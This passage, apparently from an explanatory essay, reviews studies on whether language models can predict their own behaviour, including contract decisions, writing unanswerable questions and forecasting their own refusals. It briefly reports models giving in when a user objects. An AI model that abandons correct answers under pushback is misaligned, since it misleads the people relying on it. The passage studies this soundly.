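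Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts fitted their stated estimates, as one would expect if the estimates expressed something that guides behaviour. But the models gave an estimate along with each decision, so they may only have been making the two pieces of text consistent.

Models did worse on other tests. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), they had to write a question that they could not answer. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. None used an easy solution, such as asking for the factors of a very large number. They also had trouble predicting whether they would refuse a request.

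*Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models could predict their behaviour, such as giving in when a user objected, rather than their success at tasks. Models' general descriptions of themselves barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The models apparently answered from a general idea of how AI systems behave. Training a model on its own record taught it to make some narrow predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour being predicted.

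General knowledge of what is difficult can still support a useful forecast, but it is least likely to help where a model's weaknesses differ from what people would expect. The coffee-mug question looks easy, so a model that judged by appearances would forecast success. An assessor whose scales did not cover whatever makes the picture hard to read might do the same.
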